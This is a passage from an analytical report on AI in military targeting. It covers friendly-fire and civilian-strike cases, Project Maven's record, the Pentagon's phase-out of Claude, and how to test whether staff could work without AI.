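The software in the US Army's Patriot system tracks objects on radar and classifies each one by how it moves. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, it classified an object near the Kuwaiti border as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

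A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The soldiers' training had concentrated on general threats rather than on recognising false alarms, and the communications equipment that should have linked them to their headquarters was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that if the soldiers had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

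The crew therefore had little evidence that the label was wrong. They might have reasoned that such missiles usually come from aircraft and that Iraq's air force wasn't flying, but they had a minute to do so, and waiting could have killed them if the label had been right.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In the meantime, an American F-16 pilot had fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet, though nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. It found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly, as it had in exercises before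 the war. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

Mistakes were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would then be false, even though the software was right about 99.99 percent of flights. An operator who knew only the 99.99 percent figure would trust an alarm far too much.

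### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the ship's recordings with the crew's accounts. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors had reported it at about 7,800 feet, descending and picking up speed. One operator, who had left the cursor over Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner took off from there, also reported a military code. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The captain heard these reports and decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

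Better information was available. The ship's screens showed the correct altitude, and the airline timetable listed the flight, although it had left 27 minutes late. An officer had said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged that it was not a threat.

Fogarty thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the sailors to misread the data. The inquiry did not find the captain negligent, given what the crew had reported. O'Connor writes that later investigations also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. But the display made this error easier to make. The large screens didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read a series of numbers on a small display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Anyone could have noticed this weakness in a quiet training session, and Fogarty recommended changing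 the display.

A log of decisions would show that the Patriot crew had accepted the computer's classification and that the Vincennes crew had acted against the computer's data. Someone looking for rubber-stamping might count the Vincennes as a healthy sign, even though its crew had acted against the data because they misread the altitude, not because they had examined it and found a reason to doubt it.

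Distrusting the computer might have saved the Tornado, but trusting it might have saved the airliner, so neither rule would have been safe for both crews. They needed more specific remedies. The Patriot crew needed narrower criteria, a working link to headquarters and practice with false alarms, while the Vincennes crew needed a screen that clearly showed when an aircraft was climbing.

### Minab

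On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. An early Iranian government count put the dead at 168, but in April the local prosecutor lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026) named at least 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, in a record it last updated in October. Boys had classes on the school's ground floor, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead, though many reports call it a girls' school.

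The school had once been part of a military base but had long been civilian, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that American intelligence maps didn't show the change. One reason may be that nobody had been paying much attention to such sites. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy, a priority target in this war, had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

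The public information that American analysts missed included the school's website, which had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Three sources also told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to do so.

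If CNN's sources are right, part of the software worked as it should by flagging that the record was old and needed checking, and people ignored the alert. In that respect Minab would resemble the Vincennes more than Patriot, though the officials who ignored the alerts presumably had much longer than four minutes. We don't know how many alerts there were. If half the entries on the target list carried the same warning, staff may have learned to click past it, and it would have done little to help them pick out this entry.

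The claim that people relied too much on AI is harder to assess. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed to the strike. The article's headline goes further than its own summary. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

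Even when software displays a database entry exactly as designed, an officer can trust the entry too much because it appears on a tidy screen next to hundreds of others that look equally well checked. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. That is some defence of the programming, but little evidence of whether the reviewers were checking what they saw.

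The published accounts also disagree about how the school became a target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on a list that American analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. They said people would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The Arms Control Association writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. It also quotes officials who told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime".

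The date the school was added to the list would largely settle whether an AI model put it there. If it was already listed in 2015, no present-day model did. But according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, analysts added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it isn't clear whether the school was one of them. If it was, investigators would need to know whether a person or a program proposed it, and on what evidence.

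The US military may already know what went wrong in the strike on a school in Iran. The US opened a formal investigation in March after the preliminary assessment found it at fault, and planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). By July, investigators had interviewed service members, but the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

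Central Command has since tightened its targeting process and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This is a sensible response to an outdated map if the software checks every site on a list, including those that nobody thinks suspicious. It also creates a new risk, because an analyst who knows that a program has checked the images for changes has less reason to look at them, and laboratory subjects were poor at noticing what an automated aid had missed.

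### A stale record or a model's error

At least four different failures could have put a school on a strike list, and each would leave different evidence. People often call any mistake that passes through an AI-enabled platform an AI mistake.

| Failure | How it could happen at a school | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| People kept an outdated record | Nobody changed "barracks" to "school" after the site became civilian | The same wrong entry in files older than the AI system |
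| A model made a new mistake | Image recognition labelled a school as a barracks | Correct source records, and a wrong label that first appears in the model's output |
| Software made an old record look current | A summary listed "barracks" but left out the date of the last check | An old date in the source file that was missing from the reviewer's screen |
| People ignored a correct warning | An alert asked for a new check, and someone dismissed it | A logged alert, followed by approval without a new check |

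The public evidence on Minab best fits an outdated record and an ignored warning. Nothing published so far shows that a model labelled the school as a military building. Software could have made an old record look current. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents inside Maven, and a summary can easily omit a date, but no public evidence shows that this happened with the school. The New York Times reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, but it did not say what they concluded.

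A simple test of whether a model caused the error is whether the school would have been on the target list without it. If so, the model didn't create the mistake, but it may have helped turn it into a strike by letting the force hit more targets. Suppose one entry in 500 on an old list is a building that has since become civilian. A force that strikes 100 targets from that list on its first day would hit such a building in about one war in five, while a force that strikes 1,000 would hit about two that day.

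People can be responsible for an outdated target record while software adds to the harm by getting through the target list faster. Keeping the records up to date would address the first problem, and striking no faster than staff can recheck the entries would address the second. A better image-recognition model would solve neither unless someone used it to search for changes at the listed sites.

### A car in Barisha

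In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Shabibi writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm.

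As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the men inside as a threat. A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more chances to stop an attacker, but also more chances to hit passers-by unless someone can work out who is inside. There may have been very little time to do that during a night raid.

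Barisha therefore doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias well. The detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy, but to assess its effect on the raid, someone would have to ask what the commander did with the information and whether the same people would be alive if the software had also missed the car.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the programme. For seven years, anyone studying the case from public sources would have had no reason to think AI was involved.

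### Two years before and after in Somalia

Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017 at an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published jointly with Airwars, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the summary's totals.

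| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

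The second part is more worrying for anyone who expects AI to make strikes more precise, but it is also less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The two shares differ by around 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce the difference. Deaths per strike vary even more, since one bad strike can kill a dozen people.

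American rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The joint analysis acknowledges all of this. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without software.

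We can use the timing to roughly separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven. The rules changed nine months before the software arrived, so the "before" period includes most of a year under the looser rules. The War Horse, an American news outlet that covers the military, counted 19 strikes in 2016 using Airwars data. If that count uses the same definition as the 64, about 45 of the 64 strikes took place in 2017, though a few of those may date from December 2015. The yearly pace would then have risen from 19 in 2016 to about 45 in 2017 and about 76 in each of the next two years.

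On those numbers, strikes more than doubled before Maven could have had any effect, and rose by about another two thirds after that. The first jump fits the change in rules. The second could come from the software, from officers getting used to their new freedom, or from a decision to step up the war. The Intercept (2025) also reported that civilian casualties rose across several American war zones after Trump relaxed targeting principles, so there is less need for a cause specific to Somalia.

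A monthly count of strikes in Somalia for 2017 and 2018 would be a better test. If the pace had levelled off by the autumn of 2017 and climbed again as soon as Maven came into use, that would suggest the software contributed to the later rise. Comparing Somalia with a war zone where the rules changed but Maven arrived much later would be better still. Both tests would need to track the harm per strike as well as the number of strikes.

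The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older page on the whole campaign since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions, of which the US military has confirmed five. The new analysis reports at least 104 deaths in just four years, more than the older minimum for the entire campaign. The new analysis may include strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, or Airwars may have added records since the older page.

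No one outside the military knows how well Maven worked in Somalia, either. According to Manson's book, its first models were right less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. But developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so they may have done better there than elsewhere. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. That may explain why the military was willing to try immature software there, but it doesn't show that the software chose a wrong target.

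The analysis therefore can't establish that Maven caused any deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Its narrower finding, that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm in Somalia, is better supported, although looser rules could have hidden a real improvement in accuracy. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the findings, a spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as reported, included no figures to support this.

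### When nobody recorded the AI's part

Secrecy and missing records cause different problems. If the military keeps a classified log of what Maven displayed, an investigator with clearance can still find out what went wrong, although the public has to take the investigator's word for it. If no log exists, nobody can find out.

An American strike in Iraq in February 2024 seems to belong to the second group. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from the parked car it hit. The US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's technology chief, said machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

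When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had no way of knowing whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, because investigators who cannot tell whether a target came from Maven will find no indication that it did.

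Military investigations may often leave out the role of technology. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and says that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments are mainly meant to decide whether a report of civilian harm is credible. The lack of recorded AI failures in these files is therefore almost no evidence of how often AI has failed.

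Other inquiries examine whether people followed the rules. That can produce a fair verdict on the people involved, but an inquiry that stops there would miss a bad model that everyone had used as instructed. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia, carried out after Maven had arrived there. The investigation acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. The Patriot crew also met their criteria for firing, and the important finding in that case was that the criteria were too broad.

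Even when the AI's role wasn't recorded, investigators can identify the weapon from its fragments, establish the building's true use from public sources, date the intelligence in the target file, and ask who approved the strike and what they had been told. At Minab, this evidence makes a strong case that American intelligence was out of date. But it can't show whether a model's summary reassured a reviewer, or whether the reviewer would have looked more closely at a plain list. Asking the reviewers only partly fills this gap, because pilots in an experiment remembered seeing confirming signs that weren't there.

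Militaries could technically record the missing link between a strike and its software. By 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with the information into the target folder, an investigator could at least tell which strikes to examine. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Jessica Dorsey, whose legal work on proportionality raised a related concern, said that a state "has responsibility to know" whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

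Inquiries also study only the strikes that somebody complained about. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the decision afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine makes it. If a model mislabels a truck, nobody questions the strike, and developers later use the strike records to evaluate or retrain the model, they will count the mistake as a success.

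## Could the work go on if the system were taken away?

After the Venezuela raid in January 2026, Emil Michael described a "whoa moment" about the possibility of losing Claude in the middle of an operation, with no other model to turn to. Within two months, the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal while using it in a war, and so unintentionally began to test whether it could manage without it.

This unplanned withdrawal test was a poor one because the deadline kept moving, other models replaced Claude, and the officials who described the result gave no measurements of the work before and after the withdrawal.

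### Taking Claude out

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. That label lets the government bar a company from defence contracts because its products might enable spying or sabotage. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, as Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. Anthropic sued. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and in October the company asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

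On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. She warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the Iran war at the time. If officials believed the warning and could easily have managed without Claude, they would presumably have switched it off that week. The delay suggests they thought removing it abruptly would do more harm than using it for up to six more months. But they may not have taken the warning very seriously, since Davies issued an almost identical memo in April that no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

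The deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Much of the delay came from paperwork rather than dependence, because each memo restarted the 180-day clock. The Air Force took seven weeks to pass on the April order in a memo of less than a page.

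Davies said she would consider exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". The applications would show which uses the people who depend on them consider hard to replace. They would need careful reading, because units that like Claude have a reason to exaggerate and some others may not apply for fear of trouble. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

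Some users may not have known that they depended on Claude. Software companies build on each other's products, so it may not be obvious when an application relies on Anthropic, as Breaking Defense points out. Suppose a contractor supplies a program that forecasts ammunition stocks, and a subcontractor's document reader inside it sends delivery notes to Claude. The logistics officer might learn of this only when the forecasts stopped. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find every such use and until 1 September to remove it.

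The military used Claude mainly to summarise intelligence reports and find patterns in them, a source familiar with its use told CBS News. It ran on top of other software and could not send commands to weapons, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A staff that lost it would therefore first notice a growing backlog of reports.

By March, an official told Reuters, staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were in some cases doing it by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is the closest the episode comes to a real withdrawal test. It shows that some staff could still do the work, but the official didn't say how long it took them, how many searches they gave up on or how many mistakes they made.

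A Pentagon technologist said other staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks). Some users expected the dispute to end and were preparing to go back to Claude. People who expect to get a tool back in a few months have little reason to relearn the old way of working.

In April, the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts communications, was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, parts of the agency lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, after the government put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and the company had to pull back their release. Some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes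 limits* (2026).

That was closer to the sudden loss Michael had feared, though the government's own export rules caused it, not a crash or a refusal. The loss was probably partial, because the agency may have kept earlier versions and had limited uses for the new one. The work affected was also different from choosing targets for air strikes. The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost Mythos too.

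### Reports of a smooth change

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

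Both men had reasons to say the change had gone smoothly. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch between models. Neither explained what he had measured. Ninety percent could be a share of systems, users or requests, and the remaining tenth could include the most difficult work. To confirm that Maven had stopped using Claude, an outsider would need a log of which model handled each request. "No operational impact" is even vaguer, since it could mean only that no mission failed, even if staff worked longer hours to prevent failures.

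If Michael's dates are right, some of the warnings in March were too pessimistic. Joe Saunders, head of the security contractor RunSafe, had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained workflows developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 12 March Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, still spoke of connecting other language models to its products in the future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). So Palantir apparently made the change in less than six months.

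This supports the defenders' claim that a military can replace a supplier, even during a war, but it is less reassuring about an outage. A headquarters that suddenly loses its model needs another within hours, so the second model must already have security approval and connections to the data. Installing a different model can be quick, as a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, but rebuilding what people have attached to the old one takes much longer.

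The new models may also have been better or worse than Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both accounts could be right, since the companies kept releasing new versions. But popularity and speed are weak evidence of accuracy.

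A change of model can weaken human review for a while, even if the new model is more accurate. Lauren Kahn of CSET told Scientific American that she expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias early on. Users learn a model's typical mistakes by trial and error, and a new model makes different ones. Suppose analysts always check summaries for dates because the old model tended to leave them out. If the new model includes the dates but confuses two villages with similar names, that check won't catch the mistake. The Pentagon could have measured this effect by testing the same reviewers with planted errors before and after the change.

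### Replacing a model and losing AI

The removal of Claude mostly showed how disruptive it is to switch from one model to another. Switching can cause almost no disruption even if the staff would be helpless without any model. In a hypothetical intelligence cell, analysts get through 200 reports a day with Claude, 190 with a new model once they are used to it, and 40 if they have to read everything themselves. Replacing Claude reduces the cell's output by 10 reports a day, while losing all language models would reduce it by 160.

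Sankar's own figures show how different these losses could be. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At the old speed, a force that wanted to strike 1,000 targets every day would need a new team of 50 to start each morning. It would have 14 teams at work at any time, or 700 planners. Even the average American pace in Iran, about 342 targets a day, would take roughly 240 planners if the work scales evenly. These are a supplier's figures and may well be generous to the product, but they are compatible with his claim that replacing Claude had no effect. (They also imply about 14 seconds of the planner's time per strike, not counting any review by other people.)

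Several other kinds of loss are possible, because Maven has parts that could fail separately.

| What disappears | What staff would still have | Did the removal of Claude test this? |
|---|---|---|
| One language model | The map, the detections and another model | Yes, over about seven months |
| All language models | The map and the detections, with people reading the reports | Only in places, as when searches went back to Excel |
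| Image recognition | The map and the raw video | No |
| The data platform | Separate feeds, and any older programs still in service | No |
| The network | Locally stored data, radios and paper | No |

Ma reported that Michael wanted all the leading companies' models because, in his words, "I need redundancy." Having several models covers the first row of the table, and part of the second if they don't all fail together.

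Losing its connections to other systems could also make a working model much less useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI site, which had AI models but could not read an inbox or let users build agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks). The twelvefold difference is one person's impression, and the home and office tasks may have differed, but much of the benefit plausibly comes from what a model is connected to. Michael made a similar point when he acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" at the Pentagon. Other AI companies had done less to place their own engineers with customers.

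### How to tell whether people have lost the skill

A staff that loses its software has to rely on its own skill, which may have faded. This loss of skill is easy to confuse with an improvement in the software, because both widen the gap between what people can do with it and without it. To tell them apart, a unit could test its analysts with and without the software on footage that contains 100 hidden launchers, then repeat the test two years later on footage of equal difficulty.

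| | Found with the software | Found without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Two years later, if the software has improved | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Two years later, if the analysts have lost skill | 80 | 45 | 35 |

In both cases, the unit now finds 35 fewer launchers when the software fails. But the analysts have become worse at the job only in the bottom row, so that is the only case where retraining them would restore what the unit has lost. To tell which case it is in, the unit needs a record of how well its people worked without the software at the start.

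A study of colonoscopies shows one way to test this. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the video, much as Maven draws boxes around vehicles. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They looked only at examinations the doctors did without the software, in the three months before it came into routine use and the three months after.

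*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later 648, or 39 more. Allowing for the margin of error, the six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

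The useful feature of this design is that it measured experienced people on real work while the software was off. The result itself is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas.
- Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.
- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have reduced those too.

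The first objection is the most serious. If doctors kept the software for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have fewer growths to find, and the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. Budzyń and colleagues still found a lower rate after statistical adjustments, but they couldn't adjust for differences that the doctors didn't record. The study also included only 19 doctors, so a bad few months for three or four of them could have changed the overall rate.

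A military unit could avoid some of these problems. Nobody knows how many adenomas the Polish doctors missed, but an examiner who hides launchers in test footage knows how many there are and can make the footage equally difficult both times. The unit would still need about 820 unaided cases before analysts start using the AI and 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Testing a handful of analysts for an afternoon would therefore show very little.

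It helps if the unit already collects a suitable measure. Norway's national registry of bowel examinations tracks how often doctors find a polyp of at least five millimetres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses that measure in a trial that followed doctors forward in time instead of looking back at old records.

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of comparing different groups, though they usually test much simpler skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent.

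The lack of warning makes this a good model for an outage. But the people with the assistant may simply have had less practice at fractions, which is different from an analyst losing a skill that took ten years to learn.

Good results with AI are a poor guide to what people can do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with an AI's help averaged 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for people who played alone. The helped players had no reliable advantage once the AI was gone, and those who had scored highest with it tended to score lower without it. This needn't mean that anyone lost skill, because a weak player who copies the AI's moves would also do well with it and badly alone. The helped players still rated their unaided success higher than the other group did, so asking staff whether they could cope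 without the software isn't a good test either.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

Deskilling may also depend on how people use the AI. In the experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback prompted learners to think about how much of the work they were handing over. In a later unaided test, they did about as well as people who had never had AI. Asking analysts for their own label first, a remedy for over-reliance, might also help them keep their skill, but a result from learners may not carry over to experienced analysts. The evidence that AI deskills experienced analysts is itself still thin. *Faster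 AI, Uneven Frontier* sums up the field evidence as one contested study, the precedent of aviation and some small or correlational findings.

### A proper withdrawal test

A headquarters could learn much more from a planned exercise than the Pentagon learned from removing Claude. Examiners would prepare two sets of footage and reports, A and B, of equal difficulty and with known answers. Half the teams would work on A with the system and B without it, and the other half would do the reverse. In each half, some teams would start with the system and some without it. If every team did A with the system and then B without it, lower scores on B could be due to a harder set or tiredness rather than the loss of the system.

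The examiners would record output, errors, time and staff together, because any one of them can mislead. These results are invented:

| | With the system | Without it, same deadline | Without it, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hours worked by each person | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Target folders finished | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Folders with a wrong target | 5 | 3 | 6 |

When the team loses the system but keeps its deadline, its error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent. The number of wrong targets still falls, from five to three, because the team finishes far fewer folders. With no deadline, the error rate almost returns to normal, but each folder takes 12 hours of work instead of 2.4. At that rate, finishing 100 folders in one 12-hour shift would take 100 people. The useful comparison is between those 100 people and the staff the headquarters could call on, especially if it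 has shrunk its targeting cell to the 20 people that the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises.

Whether this team has failed depends on what its commander needs. Without the system, the team can keep working if the war plan calls for 25 folders a shift, though it makes mistakes more often, but it depends on the system if the plan calls for 80. The examiners should set the required output and the acceptable error rate before the test. Otherwise, a commander who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that 30 folders were enough.

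They should also compare which targets the teams choose. Two teams with the system will still disagree about some targets, and that disagreement is the baseline. Suppose every team picks 50 targets from the same material, and two teams with the system typically share 40. If a team with the system and a team without it share 38, the system has barely changed the choice. If they share only 20, it has changed the choice a great deal, even if both teams finished on time. This comparison needs separate teams, because a team that had already seen the material would remember some of its earlier choices.

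The amount of warning matters too. A unit that hears about the test two weeks ahead can print maps, rehearse and borrow experienced analysts. That is a fair test of a planned phase-out like Claude's, but Michael feared an outage in the middle of an operation, and only a surprise test comes close to that. The test should also last several days, because the team may spend the first hour finding old passwords, and if it keeps up its output on the first day by skipping sleep, it may not be able to do so on the third.

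Examiners need to decide which part of the system to switch off. If they cut the network, jam satellite navigation and remove the AI all at once, the exercise may be realistic, but nobody will know which loss stopped the work. Testing each loss in a separate run would show that. A combined run could follow, because people who can manage each loss on its own may not manage them all together. For example, a team might replace the software's detections by phoning another headquarters, which it can't do once the phones are down.

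A fair comparison also becomes harder to find over time, because Maven has replaced older programs and because office rules can require staff to use AI. One official told Vincent about an order that the team run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted people to learn a new skill, but an office with that rule soon has no recent examples of work its staff did without AI.

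The Pentagon may still learn something from the removal of Claude, because different offices gave up the model at different times. If one headquarters switched in April and a similar one in August, and only the first one's output fell by a fifth between those months while the second one's held steady, the switch was probably the cause. The comparison would be less reliable if the offices that used Claude least switched first. It would also measure only the effect of changing to a new model, except in offices where staff worked in Excel instead for part of that time.

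## How far AI has spread, as contracts and user numbers show it

Outsiders can't run a withdrawal test on a military headquarters, but they can read published government documents such as contract announcements, budget requests, orders to units and training course plans. Maven has a longer public record than most military AI. The record clearly shows that its use has spread, and a few of the documents also bear on whether staff could still work without it.

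### What the Pentagon has agreed to pay

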